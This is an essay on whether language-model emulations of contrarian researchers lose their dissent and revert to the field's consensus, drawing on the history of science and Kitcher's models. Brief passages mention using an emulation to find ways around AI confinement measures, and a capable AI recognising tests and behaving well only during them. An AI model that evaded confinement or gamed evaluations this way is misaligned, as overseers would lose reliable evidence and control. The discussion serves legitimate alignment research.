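# What is lost when an emulated contrarian researcher falls back on the field's consensus

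## Emulated researchers and the fall back to consensus

An emulated researcher is a language model that answers questions as a particular researcher would. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and it can write in many voices. To emulate a scientist, a builder gives the model that person's papers, posts or interviews and has it answer in their place. Outside research, people call such systems digital twins or clones. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of twins built from survey data, defines the task as answering new questions as the person would. It also concedes that every twin loses something, because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

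The losses in an emulation matter most when the person emulated disagrees with their field. On a problem that the person never wrote about, the model may give the field's usual answer under that person's name. This does little harm if the person would have given the same answer. But a heterodox researcher, or contrarian, is someone whose beliefs, choice of problems, methods or standards of evidence differ markedly from most of the field's. Substituting the usual answer for theirs may remove the reason for consulting them at all.

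### Three ways to build an emulation

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) lists prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning as the usual ways to ground a model in one person's data.

With prompting, the builder puts a description of the person, or the person's own words, before each question and leaves the model unchanged. One earlier project used two hours of interview transcript. Retrieval suits a body of writing too large to paste. A search program finds the passages most similar to the question and puts only those in the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the person's writings, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it tends to write like the person even without excerpts in the prompt.

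Builders often combine these methods. Wellyanto and colleagues used prompting plus retrieval over ten years of one author's private messages. They also review two earlier comparisons. In one, fine-tuning beat prompting. In the other, fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better, while retrieval did better on personal opinions and preferences. An emulated researcher needs to reproduce the person's opinions, and a good imitation of style is weak evidence that it does. When friends and colleagues of the author chatted with both him and the system about topics such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, they picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too few rounds to distinguish that rate from chance. A system could do that well without reproducing any of the author's unusual views.

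In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the methods to scientists. They collected the first-author papers of 217 AI researchers and either gave models each person's earlier work or trained separate weights for each person. They then tested the models on each person's most recent topic, which they had held out. This is close to the situation in which someone would want an emulated researcher.

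### Why people proposed it for alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims that people intend. According to the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the basic reason to automate it is that working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a lot of work, and people may have to do that work fast. Experienced researchers are few, but if they could be copied, there would be many more to do the work.

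*Project "MIRI as a Service"*, a post from March 2023 or earlier, starts from the wish to upload the minds of productive alignment groups, make thousands of copies and run them at high speed. Since nobody can do this, the post proposes a weaker substitute, which is to collect everything a person has written, fine-tune the best available language model on it, and repeat whenever a better model appears. Users of the resulting "mini-MIRI in your pocket" could ask it how to get around a set of confinement measures, what is wrong with a research roadmap, or how a supposed solution to alignment might fail. A commenter suggested putting the same questions to the emulation and the researcher and comparing their answers.

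MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. It is an odd group to choose if one expects emulations to drift towards the field's consensus. For years its staff worked on mathematical questions about ideal reasoners, while most of machine learning advanced by experiment. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares were also fairly confident that AI systems would become dangerously misaligned before they could do useful alignment research, while most others in the field were less sure. A faithful mini-MIRI ought therefore to object if asked whether to hand alignment research to something like itself.

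The post's first steps would make that faithfulness hard to achieve. Its trial prompt describes "the world's top expert in AI alignment research" and lists the expert's beliefs and topics, but includes little about how a MIRI researcher approaches an unfamiliar problem. Its proposed training set ranges from Yudkowsky's tweets to the top papers on alignment-related topics, which would mix MIRI's writing with other people's.

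A related proposal is for alignment researchers to record their working process as training data for later models. A ten-page paper can take years of thought, but it mostly records where that thought ended up. Researchers could save the edit histories of their documents and code, record their screens, keystrokes and meetings, and comment aloud as they work. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who recorded himself working on a toy problem, estimated that narrating his thoughts would add 10 to 20% to the time his normal work takes. Such recordings would show a person meeting problems for the first time, which an emulation has to imitate. But recording would be intrusive, and private conversations and sensitive research could leak.

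In *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, the alignment researcher who writes as johnswentworth argues for the idea and then gives much of the case against it. A true simulation of the researchers would do no worse than the researchers themselves, and it could run faster than real time. But people usually have in mind a model that predicts research write-ups, and they want write-ups from the future because those would contain results nobody has worked out yet. To produce them, the model must generalise far beyond the writing it learned from. He allows one exception: he might become an old researcher who repeats himself for decades, in which case his write-ups would be easy to predict but not very helpful. His main worry is that a model could generalise so well that it predicts what a hostile future AI would write under his name. A model that falls back on the field's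 consensus has the opposite problem, because it generalises too little.

### The retention formula

Four terms make the failure precise. The *consensus* is the answer that most of a field's researchers would give to a question. One researcher's *deviation* is the difference between that person's answer and the consensus answer to the same question. *Retention*, written w, is the share of the deviation that an emulation reproduces, from 0 (all lost) to 1 (all kept). *Reversion* is the emulation's movement from the person's own answer towards the consensus or towards the model's usual answer. Then:

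**emulated answer = consensus + w × (the person's deviation) + error**

The error term covers whatever else goes wrong, such as invented facts or variation between runs. If we ignore error, the answer loses (1 − w) × deviation by reverting to the consensus. This calculation requires answers on a scale, such as probabilities, ratings or budget shares. For a research plan in prose, the formula is a way of thinking, and any number for w depends on how somebody scored the plan.

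Suppose a researcher, R, rejects behavioural testing, the standard method of running an AI system through many situations and checking what it does. She thinks a capable system could recognise the tests and behave well only during them, so she wants evidence from the system's internal workings. R has written about single models, but never about how a laboratory should check a large group of cooperating AI agents before release. Someone now asks her emulation how to do this, and what share of the checking budget should go to behavioural tests. Most of the field would say 80%. R herself would say 10%, a deviation of −70 percentage points.

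| Retention | Share for behavioural tests | What the emulation recommends |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 80 − 70 = 10% | Study the agents' internals and the channels between them; treat good behaviour in tests as nearly worthless evidence |
| w = 0.5 | 80 − 35 = 45% | Run the standard tests, and spend about as much on internals as a cross-check |
| w = 0 | 80 − 0 = 80% | Run the standard tests on a larger scale, perhaps with a paragraph in R's style on their limits |

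The middle row deserves some suspicion, because neither R nor the field holds the view in it. An average of 45% could also arise if half the emulation's runs gave R's answer and half gave the field's. That is very different from every run giving an answer near 45%, but w would be the same in both cases.

A colleague of R's would have answered 75% to the same question. At w = 0, the colleague's emulation is off by 5 points from what the colleague would have said, while R's emulation is off by 70 from what R would have said. With the same retention, the error is fourteen times as large for R because R's view is fourteen times as far from the consensus.

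Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, apply nearly the same split to surveys. They divide each person's answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. They find that language models recover only about a tenth of the stable, question-specific part of the deviation. Their main score, the squared correlation between real and predicted deviations, is not quite the same as w. An emulation that halved each of R's deviations would correlate perfectly with her and score 1, though its retention would be 0.5.

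### Why retention falls with distance

Even an ideal predictor would retain less of a person's deviation from the consensus on questions further from what she wrote about. Suppose R's writings give a noisy indication of her deviation on some question. Let V be the variance of the deviations she might plausibly have, centred on zero, and N the variance of the noise. In the standard case, where both are normally distributed, the guess that minimises squared error is the indication multiplied by w = V / (V + N), and on average it keeps a share w of her deviation. On a question she discussed at length, N is small and w is close to 1. When N equals V, w is 0.5; when N is three times V, w is 0.25. With no evidence about her view, the best guess is the consensus. Training that rewards accurate prediction therefore favours reversion wherever evidence about the person runs out. Knowing that R is generally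 a contrarian is of limited help, because it gives little indication of which way she would depart from the field on a particular question.

The survey data are consistent with this. In one dataset, Ahn and colleagues found that the question-specific signal recovered by the model explained 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations on ten policy questions and 0.4 points on 29 other questions, although people's stable differences were about as large on both sets. They suggest that a description of a person gives the model information only about questions related to what the description records, but they cannot rule out that the description contained the relevant information and the model failed to use it.

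Experiments on neural networks show a similar drift. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) gave networks, including image and text classifiers, inputs less and less like their training data. The outputs tended towards a constant, close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. The researchers propose that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker internal signals, so the network's built-in constants determine the output. The pattern had exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a version of the pattern in Llama 2, an old language model. They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions, with the answers arranged so that the correct letter for questions beyond its knowledge was B half the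 time and C the other half. On new questions, the less the model knew, the closer its answers came to an even split between B and C.

These experiments tested choices among four letters, which is very different from writing an essay on agent safety, so they support the direction of the effect more than its size. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that some networks with too little evidence extend their last trend to extreme values instead of settling on a default. It also cautions that settling may be more dangerous, because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion than a wild one. That risk applies to R's emulation at w = 0, which would read like competent work.

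### The field's majority and the model's habits

So far "consensus" has meant whatever the emulation falls back on. That could be the majority view of researchers in the field, or the model's default answer, which it gives when it isn't asked to emulate anyone. The Llama 2 experiment shows how such a default can arise. The 50/50 split between B and C came from the fine-tuning data and didn't reflect any community's opinion.

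Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, distinguish the two. They had models fill in a personality questionnaire as particular social-media users and compared the results with two baselines, one based on the general population's scores and the other on the model's answers when it saw no user's text.

In research, the evidence suggests a wide gap between a model's habits and the field's consensus. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with the papers that the same communities published in 2026. On a scale where 100% is how well the human papers matched one another, the agents' ideas reached about 18%. They matched the human papers far more often on problems and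 motivations than on concrete approaches. Publications record what a community chose to work on, which is not the same as what most of its members believe, but a model whose habits were the same as the field's consensus should have come closer. Timing adds to the gap because, as *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) points out, language models' outputs mostly reflect the views in their training text, so they can lag behind a community that has changed its mind, although retrieval and fine-tuning may shorten the lag.

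The difference can corrupt a measurement of w. Suppose the model's habitual answer to R's question is 60% and the field's is 80%. An emulation that has lost all of R and fallen back on that habit answers 60%. Anyone who scores it against the field's consensus will find it 20 points of the way along the 70 points from the field's answer to R's, and will record a retention of 0.29 even though none of the shift came from R.

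Most measurements capture movement towards the model's habits, because researchers can run the model again without the person's material and compare the outputs. Measuring movement towards the field's majority view requires knowing what the majority thinks, and there is seldom a poll on a new research problem.

### The argument in premises

The case against emulating contrarians then runs as follows.

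1. A contrarian's value to a field lies mostly in the deviations. Where the contrarian agrees with the consensus, plenty of other people can supply the same answer.
2. On problems the person never worked on, reversion erases most of the deviation, so that w is close to 0.
3. New problems are what the emulation is for. On old ones, people can read what the person wrote.
4. What remains after reversion is roughly what a generic AI researcher would produce, meaning the same language model doing research without being asked to imitate anyone.

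Therefore an emulation of a contrarian adds little to a generic AI researcher.

The comparison in the fourth premise is already a practical one, since Chen, Wen and Kirchner have automated alignment researchers devising training methods against failures such as deception and sycophancy. The difference between the two kinds of fallback also matters here. If the emulation reverts to the model's habits, the premise is close to true by definition. If it reverts to the field's majority view, and the model's habits differ from that view, the emulation might still add something, but it would be the field's contribution under the contrarian's name.

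The second and fourth premises are empirical. People can test them by building emulations, giving them new problems and comparing the answers with the researcher's own and with the unprompted model's. The first is partly empirical. It depends on how often dissenters have been right and on what a community loses when nobody pursues their approach, but also on how much one values a departure from consensus that turns out to be wrong. The third is mainly a claim about what emulations are for. *Project "MIRI as a Service"* listed some uses that depend on retention on new problems and others that hardly do, such as summarising an existing MIRI paper for a newspaper.

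## What dissenters have given science, and how often they were wrong

The first premise, that a contrarian is valuable mostly for disagreeing with the field, is much older than language models. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about what a community gains from members who reject its views, and the careers of real dissenters give some idea of how far those arguments hold.

### Why philosophers have wanted dissent

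John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave four reasons for hearing an unpopular opinion. It may be true. If it is false, it may still contain a part of the truth that the prevailing opinion leaves out. Even if the prevailing opinion is the whole truth, people who never have to defend it forget the reasons for it, and eventually forget what it means. Mill thought the most common case was that each side has part of the truth. His example was Rousseau's attack on civilisation, which he considered further from the truth than the opinions it attacked, but which contained truths they lacked.

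Most of these reasons still apply when the dissenter is wrong, so frequent error would not by itself make dissent worthless. Mill exempted geometry, where all the argument is on one side, but not natural science. He thought that someone who believes in oxygen doesn't understand the grounds for that belief until they can show why the older phlogiston theory fails to explain the same facts.

Mill also thought that hearing opposing arguments from one's own teachers is not enough, and that a person must "hear them from persons who actually believe them". Where no opponents exist, he would settle for inventing some and giving them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. An emulated contrarian is at best such a devil's advocate. If it has reverted completely to the consensus, it is not even that, because it argues for the view it was supposed to challenge.

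Paul Feyerabend took Mill's argument further in *Against Method* (1975). He argued that scientists should develop theories that contradict well-confirmed ones, because some of the evidence against a theory comes to light only with the help of a rival. His main example was Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. People had watched it since the 1820s, and it contradicted the strict nineteenth-century form of thermodynamics, under which a liquid at a uniform temperature could not keep pushing things about. But nobody could measure the heat that a single particle exchanged with the liquid, so observation alone did not reveal the conflict. The rival kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, let physicists calculate how far the particles should wander, and measurements then matched the calculation.

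If Feyerabend was right, a community that abandons its rival theories loses some of its ability to discover that it is mistaken. But his argument doesn't determine how many rivals to keep, and researchers who work on them can't spend that time on something else.

Thomas Kuhn put more weight on agreement. At a 1959 conference in Utah, where psychologists were praising divergent thinking, the readiness to go off in unusual directions, he replied that science depends just as much on convergent thinking within a shared tradition. Researchers who accept the same framework can work it out in enough detail to find where it fails, and they have to know exactly what to expect before they can notice that something has gone wrong. Kuhn called the pull between the two kinds of thinking the "essential tension". He added that, strictly speaking, the professional group has to display both, which leaves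 room for individuals who lean heavily one way. On this account, a contrarian is useful partly because most of their colleagues are not contrarians. *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024) points out that Kuhn assumed a science in which individuals worked within isolated disciplines.

In *Consensus in Science* (2001), the philosopher Miriam Solomon disputes the idea that science ought to end in consensus. She writes that philosophers of science have largely dismissed Mill's doubts about consensus because they associate agreement with progress, rationality and often truth. But history has many examples of progress without consensus. She proposes first working out what makes dissent reasonable, then treating consensus as the special case in which dissent approaches zero. In her book *Social Empiricism* (2001), she suggests that one condition for reasonable dissent is that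 each competing theory should have some empirical success that its rivals lack.

Her argument raises a difficulty for the retention formula, which assumes a majority answer to fall back on. In a field divided into several camps, "the consensus" can only mean the largest camp's view, and a researcher may be far from it without being unusual.

### Continental drift and phlogiston

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. The coastlines of Africa and South America seemed to fit together, and the two continents had similar fossils and rock formations. Most geologists rejected the idea, and they had a serious reason. Kitcher (1990) recounts in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that geophysicists had apparently rigorous demonstrations that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Wegener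 died in 1930, but a few geologists continued to develop his theory, most notably Alexander du Toit in South Africa, who compared the rocks on the two sides of the South Atlantic and published *Our Wandering Continents* in 1937. In the 1960s, surveys of the ocean floor convinced most geologists that the continents do move, as parts of larger plates.

Du Toit's main contribution was to keep defending Wegener's belief that continents move. The critics were right that continents do not plough through the ocean floor as Wegener had imagined, so this was one of Mill's mixed cases. Kitcher argues that if the geophysical objections were as strong as they looked, it was irrational for du Toit as an individual to persist, but geology was better off because somebody did. It is hard to tell how much better off, because the decisive evidence came from the sea floor, and geologists might have reached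 the same conclusion from it even if du Toit had given up in 1930.

Joseph Priestley defended the phlogiston theory until his death in 1804, and he was wrong. The theory held that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. Almost every chemist in Europe accepted it in 1774, but thirty years later chemists had largely abandoned it, because Antoine Lavoisier had persuaded them that burning materials combine with oxygen instead. Kuhn thought it was probably unreasonable of Priestley to hold out so long. Kitcher doesn't dispute this, but he thinks it was no bad thing for chemistry that Priestley and a few others gave the theory every chance.

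At least one discovery supports Kitcher's view. Priestley had heated charcoal with an oxide of iron and obtained a gas that burned. He took it for a form of hydrogen, and Lavoisier's theory could not explain how those ingredients would produce hydrogen. In 1801 William Cruickshank answered the objection by showing that the gas was a compound of carbon and oxygen, now called carbon monoxide. Priestley had found a real gap in the new chemistry, although his own explanation was wrong. Someone who had accepted Lavoisier's theory would have had less reason to look for it.

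### Ulcers and AIDS

Around 1980 most doctors blamed stomach and duodenal ulcers on excess acid, made worse by stress, and thought bacteria could not live in the stomach. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981. Their paper *Unidentified Curved Bacilli in the Stomach of Patients with Gastritis and Peptic Ulceration* (1984) described 100 consecutive patients who had come for a stomach examination. Warren and Marshall found the bacteria in 58 of them, including nearly all those with ulcers.

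This was only a correlation, and the bacteria might have settled in tissue that acid had already damaged. Marshall therefore drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. He did not develop an ulcer, but he had shown that the infection could come before the inflammation. Later trials found that ulcers seldom returned after antibiotics had cleared the bacteria. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Warren and Marshall received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

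Warren's first contribution was his choice of problem, since he kept studying bacteria that other pathologists had seen and ignored. The belief that the bacteria caused ulcers came out of that work. The two men won the argument by meeting medicine's existing standards of evidence.

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, had made his reputation with research on retroviruses that cause cancer. From 1987 he argued that HIV, another retrovirus, was harmless, and he later attributed AIDS to recreational drugs and to AZT, the first drug for treating HIV. His standard of evidence was Koch's postulates, the nineteenth-century rules for proving that a microbe causes a disease, and he insisted that HIV satisfy them. He also thought the virus infected too few cells to destroy an immune system. Marshall had drunk his bacteria to try to satisfy the same postulates, so an observer could not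 have told from their standard of evidence which dissenter was right.

In 1987 biologists could not explain in detail how HIV destroyed the immune system, so Duesberg's demand had some merit. Whether the virus did so was a separate question, and some of the clearest evidence came from people with haemophilia, many of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. *Mortality Before and After HIV Infection in the Complete UK Population of Haemophiliacs* (Darby, Ewart and colleagues, 1995) compared patients with and without the virus. Among patients with severe haemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 of those without HIV died each year, while the rate among those with HIV had reached 81 in 1,000 by 1991–92. Both groups had the same underlying disease, and recreational drugs are an unlikely explanation for a tenfold difference, but Duesberg did not change his mind.

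In 2000 Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, appointed Duesberg to an advisory panel on AIDS together with other dissenters and several mainstream scientists. Mbeki's government was slow to provide drugs against HIV. In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 330,000 lives were lost between 2000 and 2005 because of the delay. Duesberg was one of several dissenters advising the government, and ministers made the decisions, so he isn't responsible for all of those deaths. Priestley's mistake wasted some of chemists' time but did no comparable harm.

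Solomon's condition separates these cases fairly well. Continental drift had a success of its own in the 1930s, because it explained the distribution of fossils better than its rivals did, whereas Duesberg's theory still had none by the mid-1990s. Stephenson (2021), in *Epistemic Implications of Scientific Consensus and Dissent*, concludes that dissent offers science more benefits than consensus does, but that some dissent impedes science and communities need ways to limit the damage.

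### The missing count of failures

We can't tell from these four episodes how often dissenters are right. People remember Wegener, Warren and Marshall because they were proved right, and Duesberg because his error was so harmful. Nobody has a reliable count of the dissenters who were wrong, did little damage and were forgotten, and there could be hundreds of them for every Marshall. This is the main objection to using history to argue for contrarians.

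The count would be difficult to make because many failed dissenters published little or left research. Someone would also have to decide who qualifies, since a crank with no training and a professor with one odd opinion are both dissenters in a sense. The result would also depend on the date. A historian counting in 1940 would probably have put Wegener among the failures.

Defenders of dissent can reply that a research community may gain from spreading its effort over competing approaches, even if dissenters are usually wrong. Suppose supporting a dissenter's work takes 1 unit of resources, and a dissenter who turns out to be right is worth 200. If being wrong does no further harm, the support is worthwhile on average as long as more than 1 dissenter in 200 is right. Kitcher has a mathematical model in which a community does best by putting some of its researchers on the less promising approach.

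Now suppose each dissenter who is wrong also does 5 units of harm, because people act on the mistaken view. If p is the share who are right, support is now worthwhile only when 200p is greater than 1 + 5(1 − p), so p has to exceed about 1 in 34. The figures in both versions are invented, and no one knows the real ones for any field. But the calculation does show that the case for dissent depends heavily on keeping the harm from failures small. A community can usually do this by letting people pursue an unpopular theory without itself acting on it. Chemists could ignore Priestley's books, but South African patients had no such protection from their government's policy.

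The reply also has less force for emulation than it seems to, because it concerns a varied group of dissenters, whose errors differ and whose occasional successes make up for the rest. A thousand faithful copies of one contrarian, like those imagined in *Project "MIRI as a Service"*, would mostly share that person's mistakes, so they would be closer to one independent attempt than to a thousand. If the copies have reverted to the consensus, the community is no longer trying the dissenter's approach at all.

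### What happens after eminent scientists die

One way to avoid the selection problem is to choose cases without considering who turned out to be right. The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this in the life sciences. The study began with 12,935 leading researchers, about 5% of the profession, selected for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or academy memberships. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

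The economists took each paper on which the star was last author in the final five years of life, and looked up the most closely related articles in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. In these sciences, the last author is usually the head of the laboratory. PubMed's program finds related articles by comparing titles, abstracts and subject keywords, without using authorship or citations. The economists counted each set of related articles as one subfield. There were 3,076 subfields, with a median of 58 articles at the time of the star's death.

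The controls were 31,142 subfields around papers by 5,809 stars who were still alive. Each control paper came from the same journal and year as a dead star's paper and had a similar number of authors and citations. Its star was within five years of the dead star's age. The researchers compared how the number of articles per year changed in each group after the death. They left out the star's own papers, because losing those would automatically have produced a drop.

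After a star's death, articles by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the controls, while articles by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6%. The earlier working paper by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), as revised in 2018, also reports 8.6%. Total output rose by about 5.2%, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no change. The effects grew with time, and after five years the gain in articles by non-collaborators fully offset the loss from co-authors.

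The additional work was unusually influential. Non-collaborators published about 38% more articles that eventually ranked among the most-cited 1% of biomedical papers from their year, and about 26% more that ranked in the next 4%. The number in the least-cited quarter did not increase. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, although they were not necessarily young. They took up its central questions, but drew on newer research from other areas and relied less on the subfield's own work.

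Stars seldom kept these people out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant review panels, and only three edited journals. The rise was larger where the star had been more eminent, at about 13% for stars with above-median citations and 4% for the others. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to discourage outsiders, though they call these comparisons correlations. Fewer outsiders also seemed to arrive where the subfield was close-knit or the star's collaborators had influence over funding, but many of those differences were not statistically significant.

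This is good evidence that one person's presence can keep valuable work out of a subfield. A field's published majority view therefore partly reflects who chose to stay away, and a language model that learns the consensus from publications will learn it without those people's contributions.

The study is much weaker evidence about dissent, because it did not measure whether the stars held orthodox views or whether the newcomers disagreed with them. A star with eccentric opinions could discourage outsiders as much as a conventional one. An index based on later citations suggested that the newcomers' articles had not radically disrupted their subfields. Planck's own point was closer to the idea that established scientists are slower than beginners to accept a revolutionary theory, and earlier research had found little support for that either.

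The study also does not show that science as a whole gained. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their additional articles replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The working paper concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published version instead calls the implications for welfare ambiguous, because gatekeeping might help a young field build on shared methods. An emulation that kept expressing a dead star's opinions could conceivably keep deterring outsiders, if they took it seriously.

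### What contrarians contribute without dissenting

Some of these dissenters' contributions to science had little to do with their dissent. Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774, and Lavoisier then used the discovery to overthrow Priestley's theory. The people who later thought Duesberg dangerously wrong about HIV respected his early work on retroviruses. A geologist who rejected continental drift could still use du Toit's descriptions of rocks.

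A defender of the first premise can answer that other people could have supplied these things. This is a good answer for oxygen, which the Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele isolated independently at about the same time. But experimenters that skilled were scarce, so losing one who happened to be a contrarian would have hurt the scientific community even if all of his unusual opinions were worthless. How much this matters for an emulation depends on whether the generic AI researcher already has the skill.

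Careful criticism is harder to classify. If a contrarian finds a mistake in a proof, everyone competent will agree once they have seen it, so the verdict matches what the field would say on reflection. The contrarian departed from the field earlier, by deciding to check that proof. Similarly, any chemist could recognise that Priestley's burning gas needed explaining, but Priestley had a motive to look for results that the new chemistry couldn't handle. An emulation might be able to find such a problem and still miss it because, like most of the field, it did not think to look.

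So the premise is reasonable for what a contrarian adds that colleagues can't, but too strong if it is applied to everything the person does. It also covers several kinds of deviation, which show up very differently in writing.

### Which deviations reach the page

| Kind of deviation | Example | What publications usually contain | What they usually leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Wegener on moving continents | The claim and the arguments for it | How the person would extend it to an unfamiliar question |
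| Choice of problem | Warren on stomach bacteria | The problem chosen | The problems rejected, and why |
| Method | Marshall's attempts to grow the bacteria | The procedure that worked | Failed attempts and practical judgement |
| Standard of evidence | Duesberg on Koch's postulates | Verdicts on particular results, and sometimes a stated rule | How strictly the person would apply the rule to new evidence |
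| Persistence | du Toit and Priestley | A run of publications on one subject | What would have made the person stop |

A dissenter's beliefs are the easiest kind of deviation to recover, because dissenters write to persuade people of them. Wegener and du Toit each set out theirs in a book. With the other kinds, a reader mostly sees results and has to infer the habits that produced them.

For months the laboratory threw away Marshall's culture plates after about two days, as was routine, and nothing grew. The bacteria finally appeared at Easter 1982, on a plate left in the incubator over the long weekend. Once this was in print, anyone could copy the longer incubation. Before then, Marshall's writings would not have led an emulation to it, because Marshall had not thought of it either. Some valuable departures from routine are accidents, and they can be reproduced only if somebody is doing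 the experiment.

The deaths of star scientists also give a rough idea of what publications fail to preserve. After a star died, co-authors' output in the subfield fell by a fifth, even though the star's papers were still available and the co-authors knew them better than most. Some of this drop probably came from the loss of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but don't write down. Azoulay and colleagues mention that techniques may remain partly tacit long after their discovery. But the co-authors may also have lost a laboratory, grants or a reason to stay with the topic, and the figure doesn't separate these causes.

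Standards of evidence probably matter more than any list of beliefs on new problems, because people use them to form new beliefs. R, the imaginary researcher who distrusts behavioural tests, had written that such tests are poor evidence about single AI models. An emulation could learn to repeat that sentence whenever someone asks about a single model. To answer as she would about a large group of cooperating agents, it would also need her standards of evidence and her reasons for them. If she never wrote these down, the emulation has to infer them from her verdicts on particular cases, and several standards may fit the same verdicts.

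## What a research community loses when its dissenters revert

An emulation that reverts to the consensus still produces research, but it follows the same approach as most of the field. This narrows the community's research portfolio, the distribution of its effort over competing approaches. Philosophers of science have used mathematical models and simulations to study how such portfolios affect discovery. None of the models discussed here contains emulations of real people, but in several of them one can remove the dissenters and see how much worse the community does.

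### Two methods for one molecule

Kitcher's model begins with chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess with the help of toy models. All the chemists agree that any one of them is more likely to succeed with crystallography, so each of them sensibly chooses it. They never find the structure, because only guessing could have worked.

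In the formal version, n of the N chemists use method I and the other N − n use method II. The chance that method I delivers the answer is p1(n), and the chance for method II is p2(N − n). Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two. His first formula for the chance that a method succeeds is:

**chance with n workers = p × (1 − e^(−kn))**

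Here p is the method's intrinsic prospects, meaning its chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers bring it close to that limit. Each worker adds less than the one before. The best split is therefore the one at which the last worker on each method adds the same amount, which happens when p1 × e^(−kn) = p2 × e^(−k(N − n)). Taking logarithms gives the best number for method I:

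**n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k**

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and the prospects are 0.5 for method I and 0.2 for method II. The formula gives 59.2, so about 59 chemists should use method I and 41 method II. Their chance of success is 0.474 + 0.174 = 0.648. If all 100 use method I, the chance is 0.497.

The chemists miss this gain because each compares the methods as if working alone. A lone chemist would have a 2.4% chance of success with method I and a 1.0% chance with method II. But a chemist who joins 99 others on method I adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the community's chance of success with that method, whereas the first chemist on method II would add almost a full point to its chance with that one. With these values of N and k, the best split assigns some chemists to method II unless its prospects are about 148 times worse than method I's.

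Chemists with less high-minded motives might do better. Kitcher imagines a neighbouring country where every chemist wants only to win the prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A crowded method is then less attractive, because more people would share the chance of winning. With the same figures, nobody gains by switching once 79 chemists are on method I and 21 are on method II. The community then has a 0.620 chance of success and gets about 82% of the possible gain, even though no chemist believes in method II. So with the right incentives, ordinary ambition can give a community some of the benefit of dissent.

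### When nine in ten revert

Kitcher did not consider emulations, but his model can be extended to them. Suppose the 41 workers on method II are emulations of dissenters, and nine in ten of them revert and work on method I instead. That leaves 4 on method II and 96 on method I, and the community's chance of success drops from 0.648 to 0.532. With no dissenters it would have been 0.497, so the community keeps about 23% of the gain from dividing the work. That share is larger than the 10% of dissenters who remain, because the first few workers on a neglected method add the most to the chance of success.

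The result changes if a method needs many workers before it gets anywhere. Kitcher's second formula describes this case:

**chance with n workers = p × (3n² − 2n³/kN) / k²N²**

This applies up to kN workers. Beyond that number the chance stays at p, so k is now the fraction of the whole community that a method needs to reach its full prospects. The chance rises slowly at first, speeds up as the method gains a critical mass of workers, and levels off near the limit. With k at 0.4, each method needs 40 of the 100 workers. If 60 use method I and 40 use the other, both methods reach their full prospects and the chance of success is 0.7, compared with 0.5 if everyone uses method I. If nine in ten of the 40 dissenters revert, the remaining 4 raise the chance from 0.5 to only 0.506, about 3% of the gain that all 40 would bring.

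| Workers still on method II | Success when each worker adds less than the last | Share of gain kept | Success when a method needs a critical mass | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (41 or 40) | 0.648 | 100% | 0.700 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.617 | 80% | 0.600 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.573 | 51% | 0.531 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.532 | 23% | 0.506 | 3% |
| 0 | 0.497 | 0% | 0.500 | 0% |

The damage from reversion therefore depends on whether a few dissenters can make progress alone, which can vary even within one researcher's work. R distrusts behavioural tests and wants to study systems' internals. A single faithful emulation of her might find a flaw in a proposed test, and the field could use that result at once. Her work on internals, however, might need shared tools and dozens of people before it could support any decision about releasing a system. If most of her emulations revert, that work may fail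 even if the remaining few still find flaws in tests.

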